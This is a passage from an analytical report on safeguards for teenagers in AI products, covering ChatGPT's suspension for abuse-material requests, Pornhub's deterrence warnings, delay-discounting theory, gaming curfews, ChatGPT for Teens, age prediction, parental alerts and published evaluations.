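A generator might not do as well, because harmful requests may be a much smaller share of what it sees. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 photo uploads are for abusive edits, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The generator would show 90 prompts to people planning abuse and 999 to people with innocent requests. These figures are invented, but they show why a company would need either a very accurate detector or a message mild enough for an innocent user to accept.

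In the interviews, 71% of teenagers wanted to reduce the burden by limiting whom the safety features apply to, for instance by switching them off in conversations with friends. That makes sense for features that protect against messages from strangers. But the audience for fake nudes is usually the user's friends, so this change would remove the prompt where it is most needed.

### Prompts inside a generator

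None of these trials took place inside an AI generator. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI published between 2019 and 2026. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and evaluated fewer, often measuring technical performance instead of protection from harm. A company could run a trial like Twitter's, and may have done so without publishing the results.

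The Twitter results may not carry over directly to image generators. A prompt in a generator has an advantage over one at the moment of posting, because it appears before the picture exists and a user who stops leaves nothing for others to share. But the user has to find a photo, upload it and describe the edit, which takes more planning than an angry reply. If the Twitter prompt worked mainly by interrupting impulses, a similar prompt may be less effective in a generator.

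Prompts to reconsider suit requests that are allowed but could go wrong, such as a mocking picture of a friend or a question about a risky dare. If a user asks to undress a classmate in a photo, the generator should refuse, because a prompt that lets the user continue would treat this as the user's choice. The evidence on wording then applies to the refusal message.

A trial could randomly show the prompt to half of the teenagers whose requests a detector flags. Counting abandoned requests would not be enough, because a count of changed behaviour can be misleading, as with Twitter's edited replies. The company would also have to check whether the same users came back with a reworded request, and whether the effect lasted beyond the first few prompts. It still could not tell whether the users who gave up had opened a different app.

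## Pauses and time limits: ChatGPT's 24-hour suspension

An enforced delay stops the user from continuing for a while, whereas a prompt to reconsider lets them carry on a second later. The delay might help a teenager whose friends are waiting for a picture. Most delays aimed at teenagers limit hours of use, as ChatGPT's Quiet Hours do. In November 2026, OpenAI began responding to a harmful request with a delay.

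### A warning, then a day without ChatGPT

In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced several measures against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including a change to how ChatGPT responds when a user asks for it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the user sees a warning that explains the consequences and points to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

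ChatGPT already blocked these requests, as Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) points out, so the pause mainly stops the user from trying again with different words. This matters because even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. A determined user could make a hundred attempts in an evening. With a 24-hour suspension after each one, they would take more than three months, and OpenAI would probably have closed the account long before then.

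Users who think a temporary suspension is a mistake can appeal through a link in the notification email, according to OpenAI's help pages. The pages give no deadline for a decision, so a 24-hour suspension may end before anyone reviews the appeal.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not released any measurement of whether the pause works. Newsroom America reports test results for an image classifier that OpenAI launched the same day, but none for the warnings or the suspension. OpenAI took advice from two child protection organisations, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, and from two researchers who study warning messages, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan.

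### Whether it covers a classmate's photo

OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers forbids them to use its services to "sexualize anyone under the age of 18", and it makes no exception for users who are under 18. According to Technopolis News, prompts seeking material that sexualises children trigger the warning. If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT to undress a 15-year-old classmate, the request fits that description.

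The pause is less certain to follow in practice. The system would have to judge from a photo and a short instruction that the classmate is under 18, and many 17-year-olds look like adults. If it judged wrongly, ChatGPT should still refuse, because OpenAI prohibits sexual deepfakes of anyone, but the user might not get the warning or the suspension. Newsroom America also describes attempts to find abusive material, which sounds more like searching for existing images than editing a photo from school. OpenAI could settle this by stating that the pause covers fake nudes of classmates.

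The route to help may not suit teenagers. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's main helpline, Stop It Now, offers anonymous support to people worried about their attraction to children. A boy trying to amuse a group chat is unlikely to think this describes him. The foundation's separate website for teenagers, Shore, would be a better place to send him.

Parents might not hear about the suspension. OpenAI notifies parents with linked accounts when their teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*), but neither press account of the November measures mentions a similar notice.

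### The warning on Pornhub

The closest forerunner is a warning on the British version of the pornography site Pornhub. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*, Aylo, which runs Pornhub, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms in several languages. Anyone who searches for one sees a message saying that the behaviour is illegal and directing them to Stop It Now. Aylo introduced the warning in February 2021 and added a chatbot in March 2022. The chatbot gave prewritten answers, and about 80% of the people who used it pressed buttons instead of typing.

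Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, analysed data up to August 2023, by which time Pornhub had shown the warning about 4.4 million times. They found a statistically significant fall in the share of searches that triggered it. Aylo also switched the chatbot off for four weeks in the summer of 2023, which allowed a comparison of three Julys:

| Month | Chatbot | Searches triggering a warning, per 100,000 |
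|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Not yet introduced | 101 |
| July 2022 | On | 80 |
| July 2023 | Off | 88 |

The chatbot probably helped a little, since the rate was lower when it was on than in either of the other months. But the rate was also lower in July 2023 than in July 2021, and the chatbot was off in both months, so much of the fall must have had another cause. That cause could be the warning itself, a general change in what people searched for, or the new wording that Aylo gave the warning in May and June 2023.

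The data cannot separate these explanations because they begin in July 2021, five months after the warning first appeared, and nobody knows how common such searches were before it. Scanlan concluded in WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* that "the deterrence messages do work". The evaluation supports the more cautious claim that these searches became rarer while the messages were in place. The "millions" in the headline refers to the number of warnings shown, not the number of people who stopped searching.

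Of about 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning, almost 82% had only one. Scanlan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people desisted, but some may have searched by accident or used a term that also has an innocent meaning. Without a comparison group that saw no warning, it is impossible to tell how many would have searched only once anyway. In Twitter's trial, most users wrote only one qualifying reply, even though half of the users never saw a prompt.

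One person could also account for several sessions, because Scanlan and colleagues tracked browsers through cookies and counted somebody who came back on another device or in a private window as new. Others may have learned that Pornhub would not show them what they wanted and gone to a different site, where the researchers could not track them.

At the other extreme, repeated warnings had no apparent effect in 5,637 sessions. This group is tiny compared with the 2.2 million, but it probably includes the people a designer would most want to stop. OpenAI's longer suspension for repeated attempts is a reasonable response.

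Few people took up the offer of help. Users asked the chatbot for information about Stop It Now 1,656 times. The chatbot appeared between 2.2 and 2.8 million times, depending on the count, so users made between six and eight requests per 10,000 appearances. The chatbot led directly to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, and the helpline identified 46 people who had probably contacted it because of the warning or the chatbot. Interest also declined, most sharply after the first three months.

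Part of the problem was that use of the chatbot peaked at 10 p.m., but the helpline closed at 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday and at 5 p.m. on Fridays, and didn't open on weekends. Some people who got through were in distress and feared that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Others only wanted someone to remove the warning.

People who saw Pornhub's warning could go on using the site without waiting, and those whose first action was a banned search typically stayed to watch legal videos. The trial is therefore evidence about a warning combined with an offer of help, which are two of the four parts of OpenAI's response, but not about the 24-hour pause.

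### Why waiting might change a decision

The theoretical case for a pause comes from research on how people value the future. Most people care less about a reward or a cost the further away it is, a tendency that psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula for it is:

*V* = *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward or cost when it arrives, *D* is the delay before it arrives, and *V* is how much it weighs in the decision now. The number *k* measures impatience. When *k* is 1 per day, a reward or cost one day away has half its full weight.

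Suppose a laugh from the group chat is worth 10 to a teenager and comes immediately. Getting caught would bring a penalty of 30, but not for three days. If *k* is 1 per day, the penalty counts for only 30 ÷ (1 + 3) = 7.5 in the decision, so the laugh outweighs it. Now suppose the teenager has to wait a day, which delays both the laugh and the penalty.

| | Weight of the laugh | Weight of the cost | Which is greater |
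|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 10 | 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 | The laugh |
| One-day wait | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | The cost |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of teenagers. Researchers' estimates of *k* for choices about money are usually far below 1 per day. The example shows only how a wait can reverse a decision without changing what the person wants. A day's delay halves the weight of an immediate laugh but reduces the weight of an already distant cost by only a fifth.

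The reversal depends on people not discounting at a constant rate. If they did, as a bank does with interest, a day's wait would reduce both values by the same proportion, and the laugh would still be worth more.

With these numbers, the cost outweighs the laugh only if the wait is longer than 12 hours. A ten-minute pause would leave the laugh at about 9.9 and the cost at about 7.5. If being with friends made the teenager twice as impatient (*k* = 2), even a full day's wait would only make the two equal. On this model, the short waits that are easiest to build into a product would do little to deter a teenager who wants the reward badly.

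In the model, the pause also has a weakness. When the 24 hours are over, the laugh is immediately available again and is worth 10 against 7.5, as before. The wait helps only if something changes in the meantime. The teenager could use the calmer hours to make a decision that is hard to undo, such as telling the group that there will be no picture. The group chat could also move on. If the joke is stale by the next evening and the laugh is worth only 7, it falls below 7.5 even at the moment of choice.

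The second possibility fits the laboratory evidence that an approving audience matters more than the presence of friends alone. A day is long enough for many group chats to lose interest. But no experiment has tested this with a generator, and a group may still be mocking a classmate it regularly targets a week later.

The consequences in the example fall on the teenager, such as a punishment or the loss of a friend. The harm to the classmate counts only as far as the teenager cares about it. A teenager who doesn't expect to be caught and doesn't care about the classmate has no reason to hold back, however long the wait.

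### Short waits before opening an app

The best field evidence on short digital delays concerns ordinary phone use. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) examines an app that steps in when people open another app they want to use less, such as Instagram. It makes them wait briefly, then asks whether they still want to continue.

The researchers followed 280 users for six weeks. In 36% of cases, people closed the app they had been about to open. They also tried to open such apps 37% less often in the sixth week than in the first. The two effects together cut actual openings by 57%. On Twitter, by contrast, prompts lost some of their effect with repetition.

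In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested each part of the design individually. Giving people an easy way to back out had the strongest effect. The wait also helped, but a message encouraging them to reflect did not. Van Royen and colleagues' experiment had already raised doubts about such messages, because teenagers' intention to harass someone fell after a delay with no message.

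These results probably overstate what a pause could achieve in a generator. The users had installed one sec because they wanted to change a habit, and Riedel developed the app. The researchers also compared attempts with the users' own first week and had no untreated group. A teenager who has just asked for a fake nude has not chosen to change a habit, and may see the wait as something to get around.

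Results are much weaker for a default that companies impose on teenagers. In March 2023, TikTok set a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, after which they have to enter a passcode to keep watching. In TikTok's own tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky that NPR reported on in 2024.

That is a fall of roughly 1.4%, and the average remained far above the limit. The limit was weak because teenagers aged 13 to 17 could enter the passcode themselves, which added friction but no real wait. According to the same documents, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage.

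### Gaming curfews in South Korea and China

South Korea tried a limit that teenagers could not simply click through. From November 2011 until the end of 2021, it barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, used national surveys of pupils and concluded that the rule had no practical effect in reducing internet use. Children could play on a parent's account, and the rule did not cover most phone games, which became far more popular while it was in force.

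China went further in 2019, when it limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it cut the limit to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues used more than 7 billion hours of play from Chinese accounts to test whether the 2019 playtime rules reduced heavy gaming (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). They defined heavy gaming as at least four hours a day on six days of the week. After the rules began, an account was 1.14 times as likely to game heavily in a given week as before.

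The data did not include players' ages, so a rise among adults could have hidden a drop among minors. The study also covers only games made with one company's software, and it does not cover the much stricter 2021 rules. A Chinese industry body reported in 2022 that more than 75% of minors played for less than three hours a week, but the industry had an interest in showing that the rules worked.

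Neither curfew closely matches OpenAI's suspension. The curfews applied to every child every night, and researchers judged them by hours of play. The suspension applies to one person after one request, and the relevant outcome is whether that person makes the picture. The curfews are still useful as evidence because users got around them easily. A time limit on an account restricts a person only to the extent that they can't use another account, and in South Korea children could avoid the curfew by using a parent's account.

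### Planned abuse, other tools and urgent needs

A pause is a poor defence against people who plan their harassment, like the Australians who took revenge on former partners, because it only postpones their next attempt. OpenAI's refusal and growing penalties are more useful against them, because they make it slow and risky to keep testing the filter.

Switching tools is the greater problem with teenagers in a group chat, because a 24-hour pause on one account leaves every other generator and nudify app available and may even push them to use one. After a plain refusal, ChatGPT could still offer a harmless edit of the same photo, which might satisfy friends who want a laugh. After a suspension it can't offer anything, so anyone who still wants a picture that evening has to look elsewhere. A company could reduce this risk by offering the harmless edit after the first request and suspending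 the account only after a second, though that would allow one more attempt to get past the filter.

A pause can also cut off someone who needs help. A girl who asks how to remove a fake nude of herself will use many of the same words as a boy who asks for one, and a detector could confuse the two requests. A teenager who is suspended at night and believes the police are coming may be as frightened as some of the callers to Stop It Now. OpenAI's decision to keep specialist support available during the pause is therefore important, but the support has to be open late in the evening and suitable for a 15-year-old.

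A narrower pause would make a mistake less serious. If the harmful request was for an image, OpenAI could switch off image tools for a day and leave the text chat running, so a teenager could still ask for advice or finish homework. This might deter teenagers less than losing the whole service. The company could test this by randomly assigning first-time offenders to one version or the other and counting how many try again, since ChatGPT would refuse the image requests in both groups.

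A delay would be dangerous for the dare request, because the person asking may already be hurt or may be trying to talk a friend out of the stunt in the next few minutes. Any wait should apply to instructions for carrying out the stunt, never to first aid or reasons to stop.

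## ChatGPT's version for teenagers and parental supervision

Since August 2026, most of OpenAI's protections for minors have been in one product, ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of ordinary ChatGPT that switches on for users known or suspected to be under 18. Parents can add further protections by linking their own account. OpenAI has described the design in detail and child-safety groups have tested it, so it is a good case for checking whether a real product follows the research on teenagers.

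### How ChatGPT estimates age

A prediction model estimates whether a user is under 18, even if the account has an adult birth date. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's inputs as the age of the account, the hours when the person is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the person stated. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person talks about.

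None of these signals is enough alone. An account that is active from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. and full of algebra questions could belong to a 15-year-old, a tutor, or a parent helping with homework.

The estimate can change as the account builds a history. When a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teenage version, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do this with a live selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company that deletes these within seven days. Once the adult's age is verified, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI strengthened the system in October so that it keeps checking new signals.

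OpenAI's rule is to default to the safer version when in doubt, but some unverified accounts must still start in the adult version, because the help page describes accounts that began there and moved later. The company has not explained how much doubt is enough to apply the rule. When a teenager opens an account with a false birth date, the model has very little information at first, so it is probably most likely to miss them in the first days.

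Age prediction also reduces adults' privacy, because to find teenage users, OpenAI has to analyse when and how adults use ChatGPT too. Adults who object can verify their age instead, if their account has the option, but they have to give Persona a selfie or a document.

### What a teenager gets

The rules for ChatGPT's teenage version come from the Under-18 Principles in OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging offline support, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. The model should also take extra care when a teenager asks for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret.

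The main content filter is called "Reduce sensitive content". It makes ChatGPT more cautious about five kinds of material:

- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour
- sexual, romantic or violent roleplay
- depictions of self-harm
- extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting and body shaming

The filter is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off. A parent with a linked account may be able to, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, though other protections stay in place. In late October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless.

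ChatGPT also suggests breaks, warns teenagers about uploading sensitive images and shows them no advertisements. It should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. When a teenager wants a quick homework answer, a reminder suggests Study Mode, which uses guiding questions to work through the problem.

Quiet Hours are off by default. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that if no parent has linked an account, the teenager has to set them.

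### Impulse, reward and peers, feature by feature

In January 2026, months before it launched the full teenage version of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that its approach to content filtering acknowledges teenage differences in "risk perception, impulse control, peer influence, and emotional regulation". But a filter does little for impulse control, because it gives the same answer to a teenager who acts on a whim and one who has planned for a week. It fits the exposure account of teenage risk taking better, since it makes some material harder to reach.

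Most of the individual features fit the psychology more closely. The table matches each feature with the explanation it suits best. These matches are an interpretation, since OpenAI has not published its own.

| Feature | Closest explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder before a sensitive image upload | Impulse | The user can continue |
| Break reminder | Impulse | Depends on time spent, whatever the user is asking for |
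| Quiet Hours | Impulse | Someone has to schedule them in advance |
| Homework reminder | Reward (a finished answer now) | The user can get the answer from another tool |
| No romantic language or claimed feelings | Reward (affection from the chatbot) | Does not affect approval from friends |
| Limits on viral challenges | Peers | Friends can still set the dare |
| Limits on extreme beauty ideals | Peers | Most comparison happens on social media |
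| Parent alerts | None of the three | Respond to signs of distress or violence |

The safeguards focus most on impulse. Quiet Hours are probably the best of those aimed at it, because a teenager or parent sets them in a calm moment and they take effect later, when stopping is harder. They would also cover the late evening, when rewards may be more tempting, as Steinberg's results on mental fatigue suggest.

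The safeguards address peer influence the least, although it is the best supported of the three explanations for the behaviour that worries schools. The filter on viral challenges does address peer norms, since a challenge spreads by showing teenagers that others are doing it. But no feature in the table responds to the presence of friends waiting to see the result. ChatGPT treats a 15-year-old the same way whether they are alone or have six friends looking over their shoulder.

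### When a teenager joined a group chat

ChatGPT once had group chats, in which several people shared one conversation with it, so it could detect that friends were present. If any member was under 18, OpenAI reduced sensitive content for everyone in the chat. Parents could also turn group chats off.

Of ChatGPT's features, this group chat rule came closest to a passenger limit for teenage drivers. It applied to the whole chat, so an 18-year-old could not get round the teenage filter for younger friends by typing the request. It still depended on the system recognising that a member was a minor, and it did not stop anyone from pasting in an answer from a private chat.

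OpenAI is now closing group chats. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join one since 9 July 2026, about six weeks before ChatGPT for Teens launched. Existing groups in Britain are read-only, and elsewhere people can keep sending messages for now. OpenAI says the reason is simplicity and does not mention teenagers. The laboratory evidence suggests that removing this audience from ChatGPT is mildly protective. But the closure also removes OpenAI's only direct sign that friends are taking part. Friends now gather on WhatsApp, on Snapchat or around one phone, where ChatGPT cannot detect them.

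### What a linked parent can do

Either a parent or a teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings the parent can then change. Image generation, voice, memory and the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models are on by default, while Quiet Hours, Study Hours and Study Mode are off. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so a teenager could continue an old one under the earlier settings.

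Parents can turn ChatGPT's image tools on or off only as a whole. Turning them off would stop a teenager from using ChatGPT to edit a classmate's photo or to illustrate a school project. A separate control for editing photos of real people would address the greater risk while blocking fewer harmless uses, but the parental controls don't include one.

Parents cannot read conversations. They receive alerts in a few situations, and trained reviewers check the first two before OpenAI sends anything:

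- a serious concern about self-harm
- behaviour that may point to disordered eating
- the deactivation of the teenager's account over violence

The last of these dates from July 2026, and OpenAI does not intend it to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. Constantin reports that the company is also working on alerts for when it pauses an account because a teenager repeatedly discusses violence.

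The list does not include sexual images of other people. A parent could learn that their child may have an eating disorder, but not that their child has repeatedly tried to make a nude image of a classmate. Parents would not learn about dangerous dares either, unless the conversation also raised a concern about self-harm.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who loses control of the settings and stops receiving alerts. The notification puts some social pressure on the teenager to stay linked. In Iowa, by contrast, only parents could waive the passenger limit.

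### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI began publishing tests of its models against standards for teenagers in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August update. The test prompts come from difficult real conversations, including attempts to get round the rules. The table shows how often two versions met the standards.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
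| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

The dare request belongs in the fifth category, where GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on more than one prompt in eight. OpenAI chose these prompts because they are hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

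OpenAI describes a gain on dangerous challenges but also writes that no difference from the earlier models was statistically significant, so the improvements are less certain than they look. If the 14-percentage-point gain was not significant, the category probably contained well under a hundred prompts.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI built its rules for teenagers into a late stage of Astra's training, which it says makes the model apply them more consistently.

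These evaluations test only the model's answers, not whether age prediction identifies the right users, whether parents receive their alerts, or whether teenagers change their behavior after seeing a reminder. A company could score 100% in every category and still have many teenagers using the adult version.

### Tests from outside

Common Sense Media tested the whole product with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after the August launch. Before the launch, testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others registered to 17-year-olds without one. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, Common Sense Media rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and calls on OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe. A year earlier, the group had rated ChatGPT "High Risk".

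Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, which is consistent with OpenAI's high scores for handling sexual content. Other protections failed, and a few did worse after the launch than before it.

The most serious failure was in parent alerts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old girl on a new account linked to a parent and spent 15 minutes talking about cutting herself. No alert came. Another tester spent 30 minutes on a different account and wrote about making a plan to end it, and again no alert came. The parent accounts received no alerts even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. Common Sense Media got the same result on more than a dozen new linked accounts.

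Timing may explain part of this. OpenAI warns that alerts may not start for a few hours after the accounts are linked, and human review also takes time. But a parent who has just linked an account because they are worried would expect alerts to work that evening. An alert that arrives much later is also of little use to someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI cautions on its help page that alerts are not real-time monitoring.

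Press coverage makes the evidence look broader than it is. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, both report the same Common Sense Media test, and Fowler writes as part of the organisation's own Youth AI Safety Institute. The only other outside evaluation dates from November 2025, when the Family Online Safety Institute tried OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenage account and found problems with age checks, slow enforcement and exposure to risky content (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*, 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI has published a trial of whether the reminders or Quiet Hours change what teenagers do.

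### How easily a teenager can get round it

The simplest way for teenagers to try to avoid the teenage version is to use ChatGPT logged out or give a false age. At the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who do this. Most of the age signals that OpenAI lists are missing for logged-out use because they come from an account's history.

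A teenager can also borrow an older sibling's or parent's account, as South Korean children did during the gaming curfew. That account would probably mix adult and teenage habits, which makes it harder to classify. If its owner has already verified their age, OpenAI no longer runs age predictions on it.

These gaps do more harm to some features than others. A teenager who wants to keep talking at 1 a.m. has a motive to avoid Quiet Hours and can use another chatbot. The reminder about uploading private photos will still reach teenagers who have never thought about the question, because they have no reason to avoid it. Safeguards that teenagers would welcome or hardly notice can therefore work even with an unreliable age check. The refusal to make fake nudes doesn't depend on an age check, because OpenAI applies it to adults as well.

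### Lawsuits and laws

OpenAI launched the teenage version while it faced a series of lawsuits, which ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) summarises. Several families allege that ChatGPT contributed to or encouraged a child's suicide. Seven families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued in April 2026 over the attacker's conversations with the chatbot. Florida sued in June, claiming among other things that OpenAI had made minors addicted without parental oversight. OpenAI has disputed the families' claims about suicide and points to the protections it has added. The alerts about self-harm and violence closely match these cases, which may be why the list omits harm to classmates.

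Some of these features are also legal requirements. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours of continued use, remind the user of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, whatever the user's age, and people injured by a violation can sue.

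OpenAI's break reminder appears after 90 minutes of use, earlier than California law requires. The law does not require the parent accounts or alerts that OpenAI offers. Its duties towards minors begin when a company knows the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to check too closely. Age prediction weakens that incentive, because a company that has placed someone in a teenage version can hardly deny knowing that they are probably under 18.

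### Few parents use the controls

Parental controls can only help families that turn them on, and most do not. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision enabled at the end of 2022, and that few of the parents who had it changed any settings. The same month, Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, told a US Senate committee that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on the app, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

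OpenAI has not published how many teenagers' ChatGPT accounts are linked to a parent's, and Torney and Radesky, who work on AI and children for Common Sense Media, say they don't know the number. Based on experience with social media, they write that parental controls fail to help most families because parents don't understand or adopt them. If uptake on ChatGPT were like Snapchat's in 2024, even a perfect alert system would reach the parents of only 2% of teenagers.

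Defaults do much better. Instagram began moving teenagers into restricted accounts in September 2024 and required those under 16 to get a parent's permission to loosen the settings. In April 2025, Instagram's owner, Meta, said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Some may have stayed because asking a parent was embarrassing, and others may have opened a second account with a false age. Even so, the gap between 97% and 10% shows how much it matters who has to act first. California's passenger limit had a similar effect on parents, many more of whom restricted passengers once the law made it normal.

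This is a reason for ChatGPT to schedule some Quiet Hours by default, for example from midnight to 6 a.m., and let a parent or teenager change them. OpenAI already takes this approach with the content filter.

### Whether supervision changes behaviour

The evidence on families who do use parental controls is mixed. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash (2018) analysed European survey data and then ran a preregistered study of British teenagers and their caregivers. They found that household filters made no consistent or practically important difference to whether teenagers had come across sexual material. In *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2024) reviewed 40 studies and found benefits in some, harm in others and no effect in the rest.

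Most of this research is observational, and parents who are already worried are more likely to install controls. That could hide a benefit of the controls, as it could have in Iowa. The research also concerns filters and monitoring apps that cover a whole device, whereas a switch inside ChatGPT controls one service completely. A parent who turns off image generation can be confident that their child's account will not make images, but the switch does not affect other apps.

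The driving research suggests a more specific way to involve parents. In the IIHS study, teenagers sped less when the car warned them first and they knew that slowing down would keep the speeding out of their parents' report. A generator could similarly refuse a first harmful request and tell the teenager that a second attempt will send a notice to the linked parent. This would give the teenager a private chance to stop and a reason to take it. ChatGPT's current alerts don't deter teenagers in this way, because they respond to signs of distress and OpenAI sends them after its own review.

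The prospect of an alert to parents may also weaken the influence of peers. In one of Steinberg's experiments, young men who played in front of two peers and a man aged 25 to 30 made choices like those of men who played alone. An alert the next day is much weaker than an older person in the room, but a teenager who expects the alert may think of the parent as part of the audience. No experiment has tested whether an alert has that effect.

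### Costs to privacy and to teenagers with unsafe homes

Teenagers have a legitimate interest in privacy, and they dislike tools that ignore it. In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) analysed 736 children's and teenagers' reviews of parental control apps. Of these reviewers, 79% gave the app two stars or fewer, and many complained that it was too restrictive or invaded their privacy. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, so the percentage doesn't represent all teenagers.

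OpenAI's design reduces this problem by giving parents a short description of the concern and no transcript. However, employees or contractors review sensitive conversations instead. A teenager may be less bothered by a stranger reading them than by a parent doing so, but should know about it beforehand.

Parental supervision is most dangerous for teenagers whose parents are abusive, hostile or controlling. An alert about self-harm could go to the parent whose violence caused it. A notice about sexual images could reveal a teenager's sexual orientation to a hostile family, or get a girl punished when she was only asking how to have a fake nude of herself removed. Teenagers can refuse to link their account to a parent's or can unlink it later, but the parent finds out, and a controlling parent may insist on the link.

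Alternatively, teenagers could choose who is told about a crisis. OpenAI already offers this, but only to adults, through Trusted Contact, which notifies one chosen person about a serious suicide concern. A version for teenagers that allowed an aunt, a grandparent or a school counsellor would help those with unsafe homes, provided that the person agreed and OpenAI checked that they were an adult. Without that check, teenagers might name a friend of the same age, who could not be expected to handle a crisis.

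### Whether teenagers would still ask for help

Teenagers might stop asking for help if they believe ChatGPT will tell their parents. In Common Sense Media's survey on AI sexual content, 42% of teenagers would feel comfortable talking to a parent about something disturbing, but the share was 57% at ages 13 and 14 and only 33% at ages 15 to 17. More teenagers (48%) would turn to close friends, and 19% would not feel comfortable talking to anyone. Parental supervision therefore suits the youngest users best, and it would make sense to ease it as they get older.

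A further 10% would feel comfortable talking to a chatbot about it, and the figure is 14% in the younger group. For some of them, a chatbot may be the first place they mention that a classmate has made a picture of them. If they expect an alert to go to their parents, they may never mention it. The survey did not cover this, and OpenAI has published nothing on whether teenagers with linked accounts hold back. The company could check by comparing how often teenagers raise sensitive subjects before and after they link an account, without reading individual conversations.

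In the same survey, 34% of teenagers wanted to talk to an adult about AI nudes or sexual content but did not know how to begin. Common Sense Media also found that 28% had learned nothing from their family about recognising fake or AI-generated content. A chatbot could help a teenager write the first message to a parent, a teacher or another relative, and let the teenager decide whether to send it. This fits OpenAI's commitment to encourage offline support and, unlike an alert, also works for the many teenagers whose parents have never linked an account.

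## Age checks in Australia and Britain

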